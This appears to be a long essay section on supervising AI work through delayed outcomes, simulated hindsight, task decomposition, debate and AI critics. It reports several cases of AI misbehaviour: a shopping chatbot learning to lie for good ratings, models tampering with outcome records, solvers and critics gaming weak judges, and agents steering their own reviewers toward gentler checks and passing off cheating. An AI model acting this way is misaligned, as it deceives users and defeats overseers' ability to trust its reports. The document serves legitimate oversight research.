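Most of these outcomes still depend on somebody noticing a problem, so tracking them gives people more time to detect a failure but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Lease renewal is a better outcome in this respect because it happens whether or not the tenant is paying attention.

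### Evidence that arrives after the next models

When outcomes take months, a developer may release newer models before it learns how an earlier model's work turned out. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 January and another every two months, and outcomes take six months. Evidence about the January model's first day of work arrives on 1 July, by which time the developer has released three more models, in March, May and July. Evidence about its work at the end of February arrives at the end of August, just before the fourth new model is released in September.

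In general, if outcomes take *d* months to appear and releases come every *r* months, the evidence arrives about *d*/*r* releases late. Correction takes longer still. The July model is already finished, so the evidence could influence September's model at the earliest, and only if the developer can analyse the evidence and retrain within two months.

Anthropic's actual releases come close to this. He and colleagues date Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025, Opus 4.5 to November and Opus 4.6 to February 2026, and Opus 4.7 followed in April. The intervals were roughly two, three and two months. Six-month outcomes from Sonnet 4.5's first weeks would have arrived in March 2026, two releases later, and a month spent analysing them would have made it three. (This leaves out other models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, so the real delay in releases was probably longer.)

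Late evidence can still be useful. If outcomes show that graders consistently approve summaries with missing deadlines, the company can retrain or replace the graders, which will help with every later model. Outcomes may also reveal early signs of trouble. If most of the changes that a team reverts within six months needed a small fix in their first two weeks, the team could treat early fixes to a new model's changes as a warning. But the subtlest failures are the least likely to show early signs, and a new model may fail in ways that the old signs don't predict.

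### Training on simulated outcomes

A developer could avoid waiting for real outcomes by simulating the consequences of a model's advice before asking anyone to rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", tested this with a shopping chatbot.

In each scenario, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of what three products offer, but the customer has to ask. In the ordinary version of the training, the customer talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy and immediately rates the conversation. In the hindsight version, the customer finds out whether the purchase has the feature before rating the conversation.

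The true utility of a decision is −1 if the customer buys something without the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. If the purchase has the feature, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so it is at most 1.

Suppose that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the chatbot falsely claims that one does, and the customer is 90 per cent convinced. The customer expects a utility of

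0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If the chatbot had told the truth, the customer would have bought nothing, for a utility of 0. A customer who rates the conversation immediately will prefer the lie, because the chatbot can change what the customer expects. It can't change what the simulated television does, so the lie has a utility of −1 once the television arrives.

Liang and colleagues used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to play the customer and simulate the outcomes, and collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. One small model trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, so its customers would have been better off buying nothing. The same model trained with hindsight had a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately,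 true utility was still 0.12.

They then tested another small model on 200 people, who knew nothing about the products except what the chatbot told them.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
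| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large difference in quality, and that even simulated outcomes can help correct this problem.

Shopping is an easy case, though, because the simulator could look up whether a television had the feature. To simulate the consequences of a flawed research plan, it would have to detect the flaw, which the reviewers couldn't do. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, since its answers don't affect them. But the chatbot might still learn to exploit those errors. If the simulator wrongly treats a certain brand as reliable, recommending that brand will earn good ratings.

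People who bought nothing also received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly told someone that no suitable television existed, that person would never have found out and might have given the chatbot a good rating.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations, in which causes interact over a long period, will need more elaborate simulations. Their own mathematics shows why the period matters. Suppose each month's outcome counts γ times as much as the previous month's, and its value lies between *r*min and *r*max. If the simulation runs from month 0 to month *N* and then stops, the error in comparing two models is at most

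γᴺ⁺¹(*r*max − *r*min)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and monthly values between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. Stopping the simulation after month 6 could leave an error of up to 4.8, compared with up to 0.7 after month 24. These are worst cases, but a developer who expects harm to build up slowly, as it did with leaded petrol, can't rely on a short simulation.

### Research with known answers

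Bowkis and colleagues propose another way to avoid waiting for outcomes. They would test AI agents on research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that researchers already know the results but the training data doesn't include them.

Suppose a model's training data end in January and a research team finishes a project in May. Testers could give the model the team's notes, code and intermediate documents up to February and ask it to continue the project. They could compare its choices with what the team found, and with the choices of people who had the same material. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having non-experts work with an agent on problems that have already been solved, to learn which ways of organising and reviewing the work lead to correct results.

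Having a model attempt completed research projects it hasn't seen is one of the few ways to test its judgement on open-ended research without waiting years for an answer. The testers would have to keep the model off the web, where it might find the published result. They would also keep needing new projects, because each new model's training data may include the old ones. Older models have more unseen projects to attempt, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, but their results are less informative about the newest models.

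A finished project shows whether its team took a good approach. But if the model proposes a different experiment that nobody ran, the testers still have to judge the plan by how good it looks. The accepted answer may also be wrong. In 1880, testers using this method would have marked down a model for doubting the luminiferous aether, which most physicists then accepted.

### Outcomes with many causes, or none in time

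Outcomes can depend on things other than the quality of the work. A tenant may miss a deadline that the summary listed correctly, and a software team may revert a sound change because a customer changed its mind. He et al. ran into this difficulty when they tried to separate the effects of three new Claude models on developers' output, because the models arrived while the company's use of AI was rising steeply. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no launch, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

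Random assignment would mostly solve this problem. If a company gives similar tasks to an old and a new model at random, other causes should affect both about equally. This can take a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the revert rate from 5 to 4 per cent, a company would need about 6,700 changes from each model. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough in two months, but a laboratory that produces 50 alignment studies a year would have far too few.

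Waiting is also unacceptable if the outcome might be a catastrophe. Developers can use outcomes to improve the lease chatbot because a missed deadline is bearable and what they learn can help the next tenant. As critics of automated safety assessments point out, a developer deciding whether an AI is safe enough to release can't wait to see whether it does irreversible harm. The developer could still check the smaller predictions behind the decision, such as how often the model will break a rule in limited use, and trust the assessment less if they are wrong.

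Safety research for future systems may not produce an outcome in time to be useful, because nobody can test a method for controlling a superintelligence until one exists. Researchers could use the method to predict something about the next ordinary model, then check the prediction when that model appears. A correct prediction would be modest evidence for the method, since it might work on every earlier model and still fail on a superintelligence.

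### Tampering with the record

Relying on outcomes is most dangerous when developers use them as rewards. In his Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt warns that models could learn to pursue rewards over longer and longer periods, and to tamper with whatever determines those rewards. He thinks this could eventually lead very capable models to take control from people, although he says the argument has many complications.

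The early versions would be less dramatic. A coding model that loses reward whenever someone reverts its work could make its changes hard to remove by making other parts of the program depend on them. It could also describe a bug fix as an improvement, or close users' bug reports as duplicates. Training on six-month outcomes could reward a model for making its work look good for six months, instead of only on the day, as training on immediate approval does.

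There is no sign of such tampering at the company that He and colleagues studied, but AI already writes part of the record there. The researchers sorted pull requests into features, bug fixes and maintenance largely by title, and they note that AI tools format titles more uniformly than people do. A company that trained a model to reduce the number of bug fixes counted this way would be letting the model write the titles used to count its own mistakes.

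The simplest precaution is never to train on outcomes, just as one wouldn't train on the verdicts of a held-out audit. The company should also keep the original reports and logs where the model can't edit them, and have people contact a random sample of users directly. Simulated outcomes are somewhat safer to train on because the model can't access the simulated world after it gives its answer, whereas a capable agent may have six months to influence a real outcome.

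## Splitting tasks into parts that people can check

A developer can't wait for outcomes when a mistake might be irreversible, and it can have experts closely audit only a sample of a model's work. Decomposition is meant to help ordinary reviewers check the work when the model delivers it, by splitting a task into smaller parts that people can judge more reliably than the whole.

### One report in twenty parts

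The charity that asked a model whether its tutoring scheme had raised exam marks could use decomposition. The model would hand over its data, code, analysis and conclusions separately, and a different person would judge each. A school secretary would compare some of the marks with the exam records, and a programmer would run the code. A statistician would check that the calculation suited the question, and the charity's director would check that the conclusions matched the figures. The charity would accept the report only if all four approved. If someone rejected a part, the developer's engineers would also know where to start looking for the cause.

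The reviewers can split each part again, for instance by checking how the model handled missing marks separately from how it copied the others. Suppose they end up with 20 parts, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing an error. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors and the model fixes those, each part has a 2 per cent chance of containing an error that they missed. If the parts are independent, the chance that a finished report contains at least one missed error is

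1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

So a third of the finished reports are faulty, even though each reviewer did fairly well. That may still be a large improvement, because someone who reads the whole report at once might catch far fewer errors. The detection rates below are invented.

| Who checks | Errors caught | Chance of a missed error in each part | Reports with at least one missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
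| Nobody | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| One person reads the whole report | 30% | 7% | 77% |
| One reviewer for each part | 80% | 2% | 33% |
| Two independent reviewers for each part | 96% | 0.4% | 8% |

Splitting the report more finely helps only if the smaller parts are easier to judge. With 40 parts, each half as likely to contain an error, reviewers who still caught 80 per cent of the errors would again leave a third of reports faulty.

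### Faults that belong to no part

The charity's report could pass all these checks and still be wrong. The marks are accurate and the code averages them correctly. The statistician receives a table of tutored and untutored pupils and approves the comparison. She might ask how pupils came to be in each group, but she wasn't given the enrolment list, which would show that many of the weakest dropped out. The director sees that the six-mark improvement in the conclusions matches the difference in the table.

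If 10 per cent of reports contain a fault like this, which nobody checking a single part can see, the share of faulty reports rises from 33 to 40 per cent. Having two reviewers for each part lowers it to about 17 per cent, but even perfect reviewers could not bring it below 10 per cent.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) was nearly published with a fault of this kind. In its experiment on AI-written software tests, a program decided every verdict mechanically, so no model had to judge another's work. An early analysis found that it mattered whether the critic came from a different model family (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but an output limit in the test setup had silently cut off the wordier model's responses. The mechanical checks missed this, and only an adversarial review of the completed analysis caught it.

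Models may be poor at looking for such faults themselves. In his essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says that models tended to choose narrow tests they were likely to pass, and were surprisingly bad at checking whether a program worked from end to end, even when he asked them to. A person should therefore follow a few cases through the whole task. If the secretary traced ten pupils from enrolment to the final table, she would probably find that some were missing from it.

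### Four ways to help a judge

Researchers have proposed several methods of scalable oversight that split up either the work or the job of judging it.

In amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly. The person uses copies of the new assistant to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. This should keep the evaluation gap narrow as long as the person can judge each small step, but a mistake in combining the answers becomes part of the next assistant's training.

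Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate work. Developers might first train a model to check whether a source supports a claim, since people can judge that fairly easily. People would then use this model when they rate whole research reports, and their better ratings would train a reward model for reports. That reward model could then help people evaluate harder work.

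In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues also proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. The debaters split the task by narrowing their argument to the point on which they disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes only the step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

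The simplest method is an AI critic, which flags possible flaws for a person to check. A critic is most useful when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. The tenant with the forty-page lease doesn't have time to search it for deadlines the summary left out, but if a critic flags a missing renewal clause on page 31, he can check that page.

### Testing assisted judges against experts

To find out whether these methods work, researchers need tasks that the judges can't do well alone but whose answers somebody knows. One way to get them is sandwiching, named for the model's position between non-experts, who may know less than it does, and experts, who can still check its work. The non-experts use the model's help to answer questions or judge its answers, and researchers compare their responses with the experts'. For the lease chatbot, tenants would judge summaries with an AI critic's help,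 and property lawyers would supply the correct verdicts.

Early results were encouraging. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. In the same year, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone.

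In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained AI critics that caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that evaluators preferred these critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases where the code contained a model's natural mistakes. The critics also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. But they also invented bugs, more often when working alone than with a person.

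Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) challenged the early optimism most directly in *Confirmation bias*. They reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy raises the combined score of person and model, but it doesn't show that people can recognise the model's mistakes, and it will help less as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

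Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which people knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three of each person's four questions. People scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting its initial answer.

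Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong. For iterative deployment this may be the more important result, because developers need to hear about those cases. But it comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of smaller questions to investigate, written by the same model, which was a simple form of decomposition. Experts thought that when the model was wrong, at least one question on the list would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction. Yet people with the list scored 73 per cent, and people without it scored 74. Both groups became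 more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

These studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models might give better guidance. But in the second study, the list often contained a useful question and people still missed the mistake. Giving people the right parts to check may not be enough if they expect the whole to be correct.

### Debate with people and with weaker models

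*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested debate on 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

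After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one answer, which could be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore seems to help people correct false beliefs. But each question had only two answers, so judges who had seen a debate were still only modestly more accurate than if they had guessed. Groups that used weighted voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

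Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though this was not statistically significant. Discussion among similar judges could also make judgments worse. Judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the right one, but the pattern was reversed in diverse groups.

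Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such mixed results. They had strong models solve 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judge the solutions. In one condition the solver defended its own answer. In the other, a critic could agree or disagree with it. Across five pairs of models, the critic improved three judges' scores by 7 to 16 points and made no difference to the other two. (The score combines how well a judge identifies right answers with how well it identifies wrong ones.)

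The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. The other two judges mostly summarised what the critic had said. Where debate worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. With only five pairs, these conditions are just a plausible hypothesis. A program could also check every answer, which isn't true of most research.

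### Debate during training

Helping a judge once is easier than helping a judge whose verdicts train the model, because training pushes the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

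When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse.

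The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, closing 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent reached by training on the correct answers. This gain is small, and the stability matters more, because a developer working on tasks without known answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. With an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit the judge sooner, though an extra round of debate offset this. These results are the best evidence so far that one of these methods can keep training focused on real quality, but they come from mathematics, where an objection is usually either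 right or wrong.

### AI reviewers in ordinary work

Developers who use AI critics outside experiments find them helpful but easily misled. Greenblatt had separate copies of a model review its work, and they usually gave a reasonable picture in simple cases. A planning agent also helped by splitting a project into smaller tasks, checking each one, and assigning any missing work to another agent.

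On harder tasks, misleading write-ups swayed the reviewers. If a reviewer pointed out that something was missing, the working model might call it a documented limitation or leave it for future work, and reviewers often accepted this. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if they hadn't been told what kind to look for, and occasionally missed it even when they had. When the working model launched the reviewer itself, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a gentler review. Projects that cheated could get better reviews than those that didn't, even when they accomplished less.

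Greenblatt estimates that, where the problems were worst, his tailored prompts and reviews resolved roughly 80 per cent of one and 50 per cent of a related one. He thinks a general-purpose version would have worked less well, because his own judgement went into the design. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately when the agents had already used other reviews to decide what to work on. These are one person's impressions, but they resemble what Kenton and colleagues measured: work that has adapted to one reviewer becomes harder for the next to judge.

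*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that three Claude 5.5 models accepted somewhat fewer plausible but wrong code changes when they reasoned for longer. Remembering the correct fix from training did not seem to help. Claude Opus accepted wrong changes more often on problems whose fix it fully recalled, though this analysis was exploratory.

Reviewers that look harder for defects may also raise more false alarms. *CR-Bench* (2026) found that having agents reflect on and revise their own reviews uncovered more defects but made the reviews much noisier, especially with a small model. If a critic raises 20 objections and only 2 are right, a busy person may stop reading before reaching either.

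AI reviewers seem particularly good at the parts of a task that people skip. Several of the scientists who assessed reviews for Kim and colleagues praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in a paper's code that human reviewers had missed. One thought the AI reviewers had done better only in this respect. A charity could sensibly have an AI reviewer check the code and a person check who is missing from the table.

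### When a debate stalls

Debate relies on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Sometimes both debaters know that an argument has a flaw, but neither can locate it. Beth Barnes called these "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after they had arisen naturally in experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which nobody knows how to find efficiently. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. Whichever range he picks, his opponent divides it again. The splitting has replaced a question that the quick test could settle with questions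 that neither debater can answer.

Their remedy is prover-estimator debate. The prover splits her argument into claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether she thinks the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim in the next round, and in the last round a person judges directly. The prover earns a reward only if she gets the direction of the error right, and a larger error earns her more.

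Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by confusing the estimator. An honest prover who knows all the answers can do much better, because she can show where the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

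An honest prover is sure of winning only if she can answer every claim in her own argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion that most studies support the drug has at most an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, however many studies there are.

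A report that is right only if all 20 of its parts are right is much less stable. Its ρ is 20, so if each part has a 2 per cent chance of error, the whole report can have up to a 40 per cent chance of error. The earlier figure of 33 per cent applies only if the errors are independent. If an argument is too unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct.

This result is still theoretical. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may get any particular question wrong. The bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so each round must contain only a few claims. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The person at the end also still has to be right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human mistakes for future work.

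### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Some parts of a task stay difficult however small they are. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a person assessing safety may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Experts could disagree about this even after reading every line of the experiment, and an assessment that relies on the wrong answer may be worthless. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of alignment research.

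Recombining the parts can also require judgement. The charity can simply require all four reviewers to approve, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities. Correct verdicts on each part can still add up to far too much confidence, as when ten favourable studies rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method, including debate, deals with this satisfactorily.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution for tasks too broad for any one expert. It estimates a model's accuracy from experts who can only say that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose a patient could have one of four illnesses. A heart specialist may not know which it is, but she can rule out heart disease. If a specialist rules out one of the three wrong answers at random for each patient, a mistaken model will have chosen that answer a third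 of the time. So if specialists have ruled out 5 per cent of the model's diagnoses, about 15 per cent are wrong in total. The developer can therefore estimate the failure rate without anyone knowing the right diagnosis, but only if the possible answers are known in advance and each expert is right about her own field.

### When splitting only moves the gap

Splitting a task into parts helps the feedback loop when it makes a failure easy to confirm. A tenant who sees the omitted clause on page 31 can send the company a complaint that its engineers can reproduce and trace to one part of the task. A critic could point out such omissions to thousands of users who would never have noticed them. But if the critic also misses details in long documents, it will raise no objection, and the tenant may trust the summary more.

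The gap moves elsewhere when judging whether the parts cover the whole task is as hard as judging the task itself. Letting the model choose the split is especially risky, because a model that overlooked the pupils who dropped out will probably not list them as something to check. Training on the reviewers' verdicts can also move the gap. In the charity example, if training halved the missed errors within each part, the share of faulty reports would fall from 40 to 26 per cent. Faults between parts would be as common as before and would make up a larger share of the remaining faults.

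It isn't yet clear how large these effects are in practice. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no frontier laboratory has documented using such scalable oversight methods in production. A developer could run a fairly cheap first test by giving two groups of reviewers the same reports with planted errors and the same total time, with one group reading whole reports and the other checking parts. Some of the errors should be in how the parts fit together, since a test without them would favour splitting.
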